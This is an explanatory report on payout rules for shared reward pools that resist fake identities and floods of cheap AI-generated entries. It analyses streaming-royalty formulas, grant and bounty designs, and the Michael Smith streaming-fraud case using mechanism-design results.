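# Designing shared reward pools that withstand floods of AI agent entries

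## What a shared reward pool is and why near-free entries strain it

A shared reward pool is a sum of money that a stated rule divides among many entrants. Subscription services use pools to pay writers and musicians, and software foundations use them to support projects that nobody owns. The total is usually set before claims come in, so admitting another entrant divides the same money into smaller shares, whereas hiring another employee adds a wage to the employer's costs. In this section, an entry is anything that can draw money from a pool, whether a track, a bug report, an application, a donation or a vote.

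Most pool rules date from when an entry took some effort. A novel took months, a useful bug report took a day or two, and even a vote required a person to cast it. AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can now produce many such entries for cents, and one person can run thousands of agents at once.

### Four kinds of pool

The largest pools are revenue shares. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for Kindle+, the Amazon reading service called Kindle Unlimited until October 2026. Amazon KDP, the company's self-publishing arm, explains that authors earn from a fund based on their share of all the pages subscribers read or listen to. A page counts only the first time a given subscriber reads it, according to Amazon KDP's *Royalties in Kindle+*, and Amazon reviews the fund's size each month. The fund for October 2026 was $67.7 million, according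 to the company notice in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Music streaming works similarly, but the sum depends more directly on sales. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its revenue, divided among rightsholders according to their share of streams.

Grant pools are funded by sponsors rather than customers. In the matching rounds of Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, sponsors put up a fund and members of the public make small donations to projects they like. Each project receives its donations plus a share of the sponsors' money that depends on how many people gave and how much. Many other grant makers have reviewers read applications instead of using counts to divide the money.

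In a bug bounty, a company or software project sets money aside for people who report security flaws and pays them based on how many valid reports they submit and how serious the flaws are. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ran a bounty until poor AI-written reports led them to close it.

In a budget vote, the voters need not be the ones who receive the money. For example, some New York City council members let residents of their districts choose among proposals for part of the capital budget. Taxpayers supply the money, the winning projects receive it, and the city counts the ballots.

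### One owner behind many names

Counting donors or ballots only makes sense if the operator can tell participants apart. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, Microsoft Research, 2002) examines how hard that is among strangers on a network. It distinguishes an entity, the person or machine that acts, from an identity, the label others see. Peer-to-peer systems of the time kept copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that one hostile machine could not destroy it. This protection fails if a single entity is behind all the identities, because that entity holds every copy. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

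Without an authority to vouch for them, two strangers can directly prove they are separate only by doing something one could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles at the same time when each takes up a whole computer. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer and create unlimited identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers also fails, because an attacker with enough identities to approve one newcomer can approve any number of them.

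Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions. This is less of a problem for a reward pool than for a peer-to-peer network, since a pool usually has an operator who can act as the authority. But someone still has to certify identities and bear the cost. Douceur also warned that a system can rely on an authority without its designers noticing. A network that treats internet addresses as identities depends on whoever assigns them, and a pool that allows one account per phone number likewise depends on the phone companies.

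In a reward pool, an identity is an account that the operator counts as one participant. Its owner is the person or organisation that controls the account and keeps its earnings. In a Sybil attack, one owner poses as many participants to gain money or influence.

AI agents make entering a shared pool repeatedly cheaper. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero and calls a waiting period for newcomers a weak barrier against patient attackers.

 

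Some systems for people rely on proof of personhood, a credential showing that an identity belongs to a human who has no other identity in the system. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that such credentials do not work for agents, because agents have no body to scan and anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, say the danger extends to "any process that uses the number of agents as a signal". They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. This shows that a count of agents is a poor guide to the number of people, though the ratio alone doesn't prove abuse, since a person may have good reasons to run ninety agents.

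Ratings of agents offer more direct evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback in ERC-8004, a blockchain-based registry system for AI agents, and flagged some of it as Sybil activity. Of the rated agents that offered a service, 81 percent had received flagged feedback in one breakdown and 94 percent in another.

### What incentive compatibility promises

Economists call rules incentive compatible when they leave participants no reason to cheat. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the concept in 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) defines a mechanism as incentive compatible if reporting private information truthfully is a dominant strategy for each participant, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

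The usual definition assumes that each participant appears only once. The Clarke-Groves mechanism, a rule for public projects described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, depends heavily on this assumption. Everyone states what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total exceeds the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the total value everyone else stated.

Suppose a footbridge costs $100 and the only two residents value it at $30 and $40. If they claim those amounts, the total is $70 and nobody builds the bridge. The first resident could get it built by claiming $70, but would then owe $100 minus the neighbour's $40 claim, or $60, for something worth $30. If the same resident instead signs up twice and claims $50 under each name, the claims total $140 and the bridge is built. Each name owes $100 minus the other claims of $90, or $10, so the resident pays $20 for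 a bridge worth $30. The neighbour owes nothing, and the organiser has to cover the remaining $80.

A rule can prevent participants from gaining by lying about value and still reward them for posing as several participants. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied this weakness in auctions, where one bidder can use several e-mail addresses, in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) attributes the problem to the classical practice of defining guarantees for each identity.

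A pool designer needs guarantees that hold for each owner. In this report, a rule is incentive-compatible if honest participation pays each owner at least as much as any manipulation would, and Sybil-proof if no owner gains by appearing as several identities.

### The arithmetic of free entry

Take the simplest pool, in which *n* entries share a sum *R* equally and each entry costs *c* to make. An entry earns *R/n*. As long as that exceeds *c*, one more entry is worth making, so entries keep arriving until

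*R/n = c*, or *n = R/c*.

A $10,000 pool draws 1,000 entries if each costs $10 to make, and 100,000 if each costs 10 cents. In both cases the entrants together spend about $10,000 to win $10,000, but with the cheaper entries the operator has a hundred times as many to handle. Anyone whose entry still costs $10 then gets 10 cents back.

A few people can flood a pool with entries. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives the example of a pool of 10 in which each identity costs 0.1 and the other players have three identities in total. A newcomer nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. If we extend the paper's formula to more identities, the newcomer does best with 14, which net about 6.8. Each of the other three identities then receives 0.59, instead of the 2.5 it would receive if the newcomer used only one.

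When all the owners play this way, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find an equilibrium in which each owner makes about *R(n − 1)/(cn²)* identities, where *n* is now the number of owners. With ten owners and the $10,000 pool, each makes 90 identities if they cost $10 apiece, or 9,000 if they cost 10 cents, for a total of 90,000 entries. The total is a little below *R/c* because each owner's new entries also reduce the earnings of that owner's earlier ones. At either price, the ten owners together spend $9,000 and keep $1,000.

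*R/c* is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because people hear about pools late and have other things to do. Many pools also pay by use, so a book without readers earns nothing, however little it cost to write. In those pools, the relevant cost is that of attracting a reader or faking one.

Operators can also limit how many entries each participant submits. Since 21 September 2026, Amazon has limited authors to creating two new titles per format per week, according to a notice that Releasebot reproduces. The notice does not mention AI. Such a limit works only to the extent that owners cannot get around it by opening more accounts.

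### Three floods with different remedies

Near-free entry can flood a pool with fake participants, worthless submissions, or perfectly acceptable entries. Operators who confuse these problems tend to choose the wrong defence.

Inventing participants, such as listeners, donors or voters, is a Sybil attack in the strict sense. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, recounts allegations that Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play each one a modest number of times. Spreading the plays across so many songs kept any single one from standing out. The remedies are to adopt a payout rule under which extra identities earn nothing, or to make fake identities too hard to create for the scheme to be worthwhile.

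Identity checks do little to stop worthless submissions, because the sender may be exactly who they say they are. Someone who sends a bug report gains on average if the chance of a payout times its size exceeds the cost of the report. With a $1,000 bounty and a report that costs 10 cents, a one in 10,000 chance is enough to break even. It helps to make senders bear part of the cost of reviewing reports, for instance through a deposit, or to make reviewing cheaper.

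An honest flood is a mass of cheap entries that breaks no rules. Real people read the books and listen to the songs, so fraud detection has nothing to find. Deezer, a French streaming service, estimated in April 2025 that AI generated 18 percent of its daily uploads. If a service admits such music, a track that someone chose to hear has earned its share under the rules. The operator can change what the pool pays for, limit entries per owner, split the pool or add money to it. Whether to do so depends on the pool's purpose. Readers who find more books they like are no worse off, but authors who live on their share may be.

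Honest and fraudulent floods can also overlap. If the allegations against Smith are true, the songs alone might have passed as an honest flood, but the bots made the scheme fraudulent.

### What runs out, and the order of decisions

In a revenue share, money is the scarce resource, because each false claim reduces somebody else's payment. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp identifies streaming fraud, told McEvoy that one percentage point of the streaming market is worth a couple of hundred million dollars a year. Hayduk has a commercial interest in the problem, but his figure is consistent with the industry's 2024 revenue of more than $20 billion.

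Bounty and grant programs run out of reviewers' time well before they run out of money. At five minutes each, 100,000 entries for a $10,000 pool take more than 8,300 hours to read, or about four years of full-time work. In a vote, each fake ballot dilutes the influence of real voters, and a narrow majority of fake ballots can direct the whole budget. In matching grants, fake donors gain influence over the sponsors' fund and, through it, money.

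The designer should start with the payout rule, because it determines how much an owner gains from one more identity or entry. If the gain is zero, much of the policing becomes unnecessary. The rule then has to fit the kind of pool, since a formula that suits subscription revenue may be useless for judging bug reports. Only then can the designer set the cost of an identity, which has to exceed whatever gain the rule still leaves and which honest entrants also have to pay. The next step is detecting the attacks that remain profitable, which works best while the operator still holds the money. Finally, the designer should estimate the figures for the whole design, including the hours of review and the profit of an attacker who has read the rules.

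## Testing whether a payout rule rewards fake or split identities

A designer can test a payout rule before any money moves by calculating what one owner earns by taking part honestly, then recalculating after changing only what that owner does. If the owner's earnings rise by more than the change cost, the rule rewards manipulation. Three changes are worth trying on any rule: the owner splits one identity into several, adds fake users who pay to take part, or pays real users to behave differently.

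### The three tests

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) defines a formal condition for each of these changes. The paper considers a subscription service where every user pays the same fee and artists share the revenue, but the conditions also apply to other pools with small adjustments.

To test whether a rule is Sybil-proof, replace one identity with several whose contributions add up to the original's, and leave everyone else as they were. The rule passes if, for every possible split,

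*payment to the new identities together ≤ payment to the original identity*.

Ghosh and colleagues require the two sides to be equal, so that owners gain nothing by merging either.

A rule is fraud-proof if added fake paying users never bring their owner more than their fees cost. Add *k* users who each pay a fee *p*, and let them behave in whatever way suits the owner best. The rule passes if

*owner's payment afterwards − owner's payment before ≤ kp*.

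A rule is bribery-proof if changing the behaviour of some users never moves more money than those users pay in fees. The inequality is the same, except that *k* now counts existing users whose behaviour changes. This test matters most when the operator has made fake accounts hard to open, because an owner can still offer to cover real subscribers' fees in return for playing particular songs.

A test has to count the payments to every account the owner might control. An older condition, click-fraud-proofness, only limits how much one user can change any single artist's payment. An owner with a thousand artist accounts could stay within that limit on each account and still collect far more than one user's fee in total. Ghosh and colleagues limit how much one user can change the combined payment to any group of artists.

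They also proved that checking one fake user or one bribed user is enough. If an extra user never brings in more than one fee, whatever the others are doing, then a hundred users added one at a time never bring in more than a hundred fees. For splits, it is safer to test several numbers of identities, because an owner's third identity can change what the first two earn.

If the operator pays out all the fees, any rule that passes the fraud test also passes the bribery test. A bribed user can be treated as someone who leaves and comes back with new habits. When the user leaves, the pool shrinks by one fee. The other artists can lose at most that fee, so the briber's artists can't gain. When the user returns, the briber gains at most one fee. This argument fails if the operator keeps a cut, because the pool then shrinks by less than a fee when the user leaves. Ghosh and colleagues showed that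 some rules then pass the fraud test but fail the bribery test.

When there is no fee, *p* is whatever the owner gives up to add a participant. For a free account, *p* is zero, so the rule passes only if the owner gains nothing from fake free accounts.

If a pool takes deposits, the designer should subtract penalties from the payments in all three tests. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, studied blockchain services whose participants lock up a stake and lose it if they attack. Suppose an attacker holds 200 units and the attack needs only 100. Under one identity, the attacker can lose all 200. An attacker who splits the stake equally between two identities and attacks with one risks only 100, so splitting helps even though it earns no extra reward. They also prove that no penalty rule can stop both this trick and the version that uses several of the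 attacker's identities in the attack.

### Equal shares

An equal-share rule gives fake listeners nothing to exploit, because listening has no effect on the payments, but it can reward splitting. Let *f(n)* be what each identity receives when there are *n* of them. An owner with one identity gets *f(n)*, and one who adds a second gets *2f(n + 1)*. If identities are free, Sybil-proofness therefore requires

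*2f(n + 1) ≤ f(n)*.

Every new identity has to cut everyone's payment at least in half. A lone entrant can receive at most the whole pool *R*, so with *n* identities each can receive at most *R/2ⁿ⁻¹*, and the total payout can be at most *nR/2ⁿ⁻¹*. For a pool of $10,000, the limits are:

| Identities | Most each can receive | Most the pool can pay out | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
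| 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 3 | $2,500 | $7,500 | 75% |
| 5 | $625 | $3,125 | 31% |
| 10 | $19.53 | $195 | 2% |
| 20 | $0.02 | $0.38 | 0.004% |

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that a rule paying exactly these amounts is Sybil-proof against any number of identities, and that no Sybil-proof rule of this kind pays out more. The rule is Sybil-proof because an owner who uses *k* identities instead of one collects *k* payments, each smaller by a factor of 2ᵏ⁻¹, and 2ᵏ⁻¹ is always at least *k*. They call the technique "pie shrinking with crowding".

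Few sponsors would want to run a pool this way. Ten honest entrants would share $195, and the other $9,805 would go unspent. Anyone with a grudge could also easily sabotage the pool, since each free identity they added would halve everybody's payment. The derivation does establish that a designer can't combine equal shares, free identities and a full payout once there are more than two entrants.

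Charging for identities helps less than one might hope. If 100 entrants share $10,000 equally, each gets $100. An owner who adds a second identity gets two shares out of 101, or $198.02, and so gains $98.02. In general the gain is

*R(n − 1)/(n(n + 1))*,

which is a fraction *(n − 1)/(n + 1)* of an honest share. With ten entrants, that means $818 against a share of $1,000. Later identities gain the owner less than the second, so an identity cost of $98.02 would stop those as well. But if honest entrants have to pay it too, they keep $1.98 each. The operator needs a cost that falls mainly on second identities, which is what identity checks try to achieve.

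The same reasoning shows how much an equal-share rule can pay if it has to withstand splitting at every crowd size. With an identity cost of *c*, the condition becomes

*f(n + 1) − c ≤ (f(n) − c)/2*.

If each identity costs *c*, only the part of the payment above *c* has to halve with each arrival. After a few dozen arrivals, that part is almost zero, and each identity gets back roughly what it cost. If identities cost $1, a $10,000 pool with 100 entrants can safely pay out about $100 in total.

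### Proportional shares

Paying for contributions instead of presence removes the gain from splitting. Suppose an entrant who contributes *v* out of a total *V* receives *Rv/V* from a pool of size *R*. An owner's combined payout then depends only on their share of the contributions, however many names they use. An owner who contributes 60 units out of 600 gets a tenth of the pool, whether the units arrive under one name or as 20 units under each of three.

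However, the rule is only as sound as its measure of contribution. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $10 and play 100 songs, and the service pays out 70 percent of the fees in proportion to plays. A song owner opens another $10 account and uses it to play their own songs 2,000 times. The pool grows from $700 to $707, the fake account generates 2,000 of the 12,000 plays, and the owner collects about $118. Bribing an existing subscriber to do the same would bring in almost as much. So the proportional rule fails both the fraud test and the bribery test, as Ghosh and colleagues proved.

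The owner profits only because the fake account plays more songs than other users do. A fake account that played 100 songs, like everyone else, would collect $7, for a loss of $3. Dividing each user's fee only among the artists that user played removes the profit, because no account can then send artists more than its own fee.

### Why Bitcoin's rule is hard to replace

Proportional payment works better when contributions are expensive to fake, and Bitcoin is the best-known case. Computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the first to solve it adds a block of transactions to the record and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning, and therefore its expected reward, is proportional to its computing power, which costs money to run.

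*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) shows that if miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Miners' names must not affect the rewards, the rule must pay out the whole reward, and no miner may gain by splitting into several identities. The fourth condition, a weak form of collusion-proofness, is that miners who merge and share the proceeds in proportion to their power must not all come out ahead.

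A small example shows most of the proof. Suppose one miner has 3 units of power and two others have 1 each. If the large miner split into three, there would be five identical miners, and each would have to receive a fifth of the reward. If the rule paid the large miner less than three-fifths, it would gain by splitting. If the rule paid it more, three separate one-unit miners would gain by merging. The large miner must therefore get exactly three-fifths. Building on this result, the same argument works for two large miners, then three, and so on.

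Dropping either of the last two conditions allows other rules. Two miners with 4 units of power each get half the reward apiece under any rule that ignores names. If rewards follow the square root of power, one of them can split into four one-unit miners and raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3. If rewards follow the square of power, the same split cuts its share from 1/2 to 1/5. The squares rule is therefore Sybil-proof, but it gives small miners a reason to merge. A pool designer who worries only about splitting could use it, but it would favor whoever is already largest.

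Chen and colleagues also considered rules that may hold back part of the reward. Under a somewhat stronger condition on collusion, the only rules that qualify divide a total payout among miners in proportion to their computing power. That total depends on the miners' combined power and never falls as it grows. If it did fall, a miner could gain by switching machines off.

In *Bitcoin*, Leshno and Strack (2020) similarly conclude that a protocol must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin if its miners are anonymous and gain nothing by consolidating or using fake identities.

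Both papers found that the result fails for miners who dislike risk. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner. Two miners who each have a 1 percent chance of $10,000 can merge and each have a 2 percent chance of $5,000, which has the same average value but less risk. Chen and colleagues proved that no all-or-nothing rule can prevent both splitting and merging among such miners, unless it pays nothing. Dividing each reward in fixed proportional parts solves the problem, so a designer who wants to discourage coalitions should pay many small shares rather than draw one winner.

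### Spending contests and committed agents

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna work with a wider class of Sybil-proof rules, known as pro-rata games. An entrant contributes *x* out of a total *X* and receives

*(x/X) · f(X)*,

where *f* can be any function of the total. Splitting changes neither the owner's contribution nor the total, so it changes nothing. With *f* fixed at *R*, this is the ordinary proportional rule. If contributions are deposits that entrants get back, everyone wants to deposit as much as possible, and the richest entrants or the best borrowers take most of the pool.

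If entrants spend the money instead, they waste most of the prize, just as owners do when they race to create identities. With *n* entrants, each spends *R(n − 1)/n²* and keeps *R/n²*. Ten entrants competing for $10,000 each spend $900 and keep $100. A Sybil-proof rule can therefore stop people from buying identities without reducing their total spending.

This class of rules also has a less obvious weakness. The usual Sybil test assumes that an owner coordinates all of its identities. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna consider an owner who launches agents that each pursue their own profit, and who can credibly promise not to coordinate them. They suggest that smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) or delegation to an AI could make such promises believable. All entrants see how many identities are competing before choosing what to contribute.

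Suppose one of the ten owners in the spending contest launches nine such agents instead of one. In equilibrium, each of the 18 contestants now spends about $525 and keeps about $31. The owner's nine agents together keep $278, up from $100 with one agent. The other nine owners each drop from $100 to $31.

Using agents that ignore one another makes the owner's heavy spending credible. The owner could have spent the same total, about $4,722, under a single name, but rivals would not have believed that the owner would stick to it. Once they had cut their spending from $900 to $525, an owner with a single name would have done better to cut back to about $2,150. Rivals who expected this would not have cut their own spending.

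In the paper's example, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and a firm facing ten rivals does best by committing eleven identities when each costs very little. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that when entrants are alike and identities are cheap enough, a rule can withstand such commitments only if the total that entrants keep shrinks about as fast as *n/2ⁿ*. In practice, the attack depends on rivals noticing the extra agents and backing off, so an operator can weaken it by hiding the number of entrants until contributions are final.

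### Goods that people value differently

Everyone values a dollar at a dollar, but some pools hand out things such as event tickets or computing time that are worth more to some entrants than to others. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, looked at how to allocate one such good, whole or in parts, when only the bidders know what it is worth to them. They required that:

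- a bidder who places no value on the good pays nothing;
- the whole good always goes to someone;
- names do not matter;
- bidding one's true value is always a best choice;
- adding a fake bidder never helps.

Only a second-price auction meets all five conditions. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and tied bidders have equal chances of winning. Any lottery that gives lower bidders a chance breaks at least one of them.

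The proof starts with one bidder who values the good at $100 and a crowd who each value it at $60. Suppose the rule gives the crowd a combined 10 percent chance of winning, however large it is. If the high bidder adds a fake $60 bid that brings the crowd to *n*, the fake gets an equal share of that chance. Winning through the fake costs at most $60 and is therefore worth at least $40, so the fake adds at least $4/*n* to the bidder's expected profit. To make the fake unprofitable, the expected profit from the bidder's real bid must fall by at least that much when the crowd grows to *n*. But the sum 4/2 + 4/3 + 4/4 + ... grows without limit, and the expected profit was at most $100 to begin with. The crowd's chance therefore can't stay at 10 percent, or at any other fixed level above zero, as the crowd grows.

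Pan and colleagues then apply the result to small auctions. A high bidder with one rival could always add many fake bidders, so the rule has to give that bidder at least $40 even without them. An averaging argument shows that this is possible only if the lower bidder never wins.

The result is a problem for anyone who wants to distribute a good widely. It is a bigger problem for a cash pool, where the prize is worth the same to everyone. Bidders would offer up to $10,000 for a $10,000 prize, and the winner would gain nothing. A more elaborate format doesn't help. Pan and colleagues prove that if a symmetric format gives owners a strategy that is best whatever others do, even one that uses fake identities, then a simple sealed-bid version with the same outcome is Sybil-proof. The same theorem therefore applies to that version.

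There are exceptions, but each has a drawback. An operator who is willing to waste much of the good can share it in proportion to bids, but has to divide the shares by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bidders, so ten bidders together receive less than a thousandth of it. Some partly random rules also pass when there are several identical items and each bidder wants only one. For example, with *m* items and closely matched bids, the operator can choose *m* winners at random from the top *m* + 1 bidders. These rules don't cover ticket resellers, who want more than one item.

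The most promising option is to weaken the guarantee. Under the strict test, a fake identity must never help, whatever the other bidders do. Under a Bayesian test, it must only not help on average, given what bidders believe about one another, when everyone else is honest and uses one identity. Pan and colleagues found a lottery that passes the Bayesian test. The operator sets a ticket price that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach the price, one of those bidders, chosen at random, wins and pays that price. Otherwise, the operator runs a second-price auction.

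Suppose ten bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $100. The formula in the paper sets the ticket price at $90, and the lottery takes place about 26 percent of the time. An honest bidder with a value of $95 makes $6.74 on average. If that bidder enters twice, the price rises to $90.91. Even if one of the bidder's two high bids always won, the bidder would make only $4.09.

The lottery gives bidders at least as much on average as the auction does, and sometimes lets someone other than the highest bidder win. But the operator has to know how values are distributed to set the price, and the guarantee doesn't cover cases where many owners use fakes at once. That makes it a poor fit for a new pool with unknown entrants. Pan and colleagues leave open how many more rules would pass if each identity carried a small cost.

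### Taking out no more than one puts in

These results point to a common principle. When an owner adds an identity and everyone else behaves as before, the total paid to the owner should rise by no more than the owner gave up to add it. For paying users, this is the fraud test. In a crowded equal-share pool, this limit keeps each payment close to the identity cost.

An identity's contribution must be a real loss to its owner. If a fake donor gives $10 to its owner's project, the owner gets the $10 back, so any matching money is profit. Ten thousand automated plays also contribute little if they cost a few cents of electricity.

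The amount can be small in some settings. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* derives a threshold for a trading system in which each identity's influence on prices shrinks as the market grows. The cost needed to deter each fake identity also shrinks, roughly as one over the square root of the number of identities. An equal-share pool lacks this advantage because honest shares shrink as fast as the gain from cheating.

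The principle still lets honest entrants profit. A musician with a thousand real listeners can earn far more than the songs cost to record, because the money comes from people the musician doesn't control. Sponsored pools are harder to design, because the entrants paid nothing in and the sponsor wants them to come out ahead. Designers have to tie the surplus to something an owner can't multiply by adding names, such as work a reviewer has accepted or a credential each person can hold only once.

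## Dividing subscription revenue among creators

A subscription service's payout rule can keep fake accounts from making a profit by never letting an account direct more money to creators than it paid. The most common way of sharing streaming revenue lacks this limit, and Michael Smith, the North Carolina musician with the AI-generated songs, made millions of dollars by exploiting that.

### Two ways to split the same fees

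Suppose *n* users each pay a fee *p*, and the service passes a fraction *a* of the money to creators. Under the pro-rata rule, all of that money goes into one pot, and

*creator's pay = anp × (plays of that creator ÷ all plays on the service)*.

Under the user-centric rule, the service divides each user's fee separately and adds up the results:

*creator's pay = sum over all users of ap × (user's plays of that creator ÷ all of that user's plays)*.

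*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) compares pro-rata and user-centric division in a service with two users. One plays the first artist 10 times, and the other plays the second artist 90 times. The example uses a typical monthly fee of $10, of which creators get $7, so there is $14 to share. Pro-rata gives the first artist $1.40 and the second $12.60. User-centric gives each artist $7.

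Pro-rata counts every play equally, while user-centric counts every user equally. In a later paper, *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025), Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prove that no rule can do both if each artist's score adds up across users and unplayed artists score zero. This is because, if plays count equally, someone who plays two artists once each has twice the influence of someone who plays a single artist once.

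Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prefer the user-centric rule. In their example, the first artist's only fan contributed $7 to the creators' pool, and the pro-rata rule sends $5.60 of it to someone the fan never played. The first artist and the fan would do better to leave the service and deal with each other directly. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero accept that pro-rata made sense when services couldn't track each listener's plays, but services can do that now.

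### What Michael Smith's accounts earned

*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, includes Smith's own figures. In an October 2017 email to himself, he counted 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 streaming accounts, for a total of 1,040. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays across all of them. At Smith's estimated average royalty of half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

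At half a cent a play, one account made 19,080 plays in a 30-day month and earned $95.40. If the account cost $10, the profit was $85.40. The half-cent rate may have been too high. In 2024 Smith boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out at 0.3 cents a play. At that rate, an account playing at the 2017 pace would still earn $57 a month.

Under the user-centric rule, the same account could send Smith's songs at most $7 a month, however many it played. All 1,040 accounts would have cost $10,400 a month and returned $7,280. Smith estimated that they returned $99,216 a month under the pro-rata rule.

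Smith usually bought family plans, which cost less per person. A user-centric service therefore has to divide what each account actually paid. If it credited every account with $7 when a family plan cost $4 per person, Smith would have made $3 on each account.

Smith needed a huge catalogue to keep each song's stream count low, and he used AI to get it. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams," he told two associates in 2018. The head of an AI music company agreed to provide between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15 percent of the revenue they generated.

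Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Smith also agreed to return $8 million, as Cooke reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). His conviction, about nine years after the scheme began, was the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

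### Five hundred fake accounts under three rules

Suppose 10,000 real users of a service each pay $10 and play the same amount of music. The service passes on 70 percent, so creators share $70,000. A fraudster then pays $5,000 to open 500 accounts and has each one play the fraudster's own songs 20 times as much as a real user plays music. Fees now total $105,000, and the creators' share rises to $73,500.

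Under pro-rata, the fake accounts generate half of all plays, so the fraudster collects half the pot. Under user-centric, each fake account returns $7.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a third rule, ScaledUserProp, which tries to keep some of pro-rata's link between plays and pay. Each user's contribution to creators rises with the number of plays, up to the full fee:

*user's contribution = the smaller of (γ × user's plays) and p*.

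The service sets the rate γ (gamma) so that the contributions add up to creators' usual share of all fees. It then divides each user's contribution among the artists that user played, in proportion to plays. The service effectively keeps a larger share of light listeners' fees than of heavy listeners' fees.

In the example, the 500 fake accounts reach the $10 maximum and send the fraudster $5,000. The remaining $68,500 comes from the real users, at $6.85 each.

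| Rule | Fraudster spends | Fraudster receives | Other creators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $5,000 | $36,750 | $36,750 |
| User-centric | $5,000 | $3,500 | $70,000 |
| ScaledUserProp | $5,000 | $5,000 | $68,500 |

ScaledUserProp barely passes the fraud test. The fraudster breaks even before paying for computers and false names, while other creators lose $1,500. Any discount on the fee would give the fraudster a profit before those costs if the operator still set the maximum at $10.

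Under the user-centric rule, the fraud doesn't change other creators' pay, and the fraudster loses $1,500. That loss may not deter everyone. Cooke notes that some people fake plays to make tracks look popular, and if a service's charts and recommendations follow play counts, $3 per account could be cheap advertising. A thief who takes over real subscribers' accounts avoids the loss because someone else pays the fee.

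### Which tests each rule passes

Ghosh and colleagues checked these three rules and a fourth, which splits each user's fee equally among all the artists that user played.

| Test | Pro-rata | User-centric | Equal split per user | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil-proof | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strongly Sybil-proof | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fraud-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribery-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

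The equal split is a bad choice for a service that AI agents can flood. Suppose a subscriber plays one musician 80 times and another 20 times. Each gets $3.50 of the subscriber's $7. If the first musician releases the same songs under nine names and the subscriber plays them all, that musician collects $6.30. An owner with a large catalogue would also need only one stray play per name to get a full share for that name.

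Pro-rata fails the bribery test because real accounts can do what Smith's did. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) cites the band Vulfpeck, which released an album of silent tracks and asked its real fans to stream it while they slept. Under the user-centric rule, each fan could have directed at most the creators' share of one subscription fee to the band.

The ordinary Sybil test holds each user's listening fixed, but the strong version also covers cases where plays move between users. Under the strong version, a group of artists must earn the same combined amount as long as the group's total plays and every other artist's total plays stay the same, regardless of which users played them.

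Only pro-rata passes this stronger test, assuming artists' names don't affect their pay. If it doesn't matter who listened, an artist's pay can depend only on the artist's plays, total plays and the number of users. Splitting an artist in two must also leave the combined pay unchanged, so 100 plays must earn as much as 60 and 40 plays together. Pay must therefore rise in a straight line with plays. Since an artist with no plays gets nothing and an artist with all the plays gets the whole pot, each artist's share of the pot must equal their share of plays, which is the pro-rata formula.

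This result also explains why a designer has to give up strong Sybil-proofness to stop fraud. A rule that ignores who listened lets an account with 20 times as many plays direct 20 times as much money. Ordinary Sybil-proofness still keeps an owner from profiting by using extra artist names.

### The price of fraud-proofness

A fraud-proof rule has to pay creators very different amounts for the same number of plays. Under the user-centric rule, for example, a subscriber who plays only one song all month sends its creator $7, while one who plays 2,000 songs sends about a third of a cent for each.

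Ghosh and colleagues measure this inequality by dividing the highest pay per play on a service by the lowest. They prove that any rule that keeps this ratio below a fixed limit fails both the fraud test and the bribery test.

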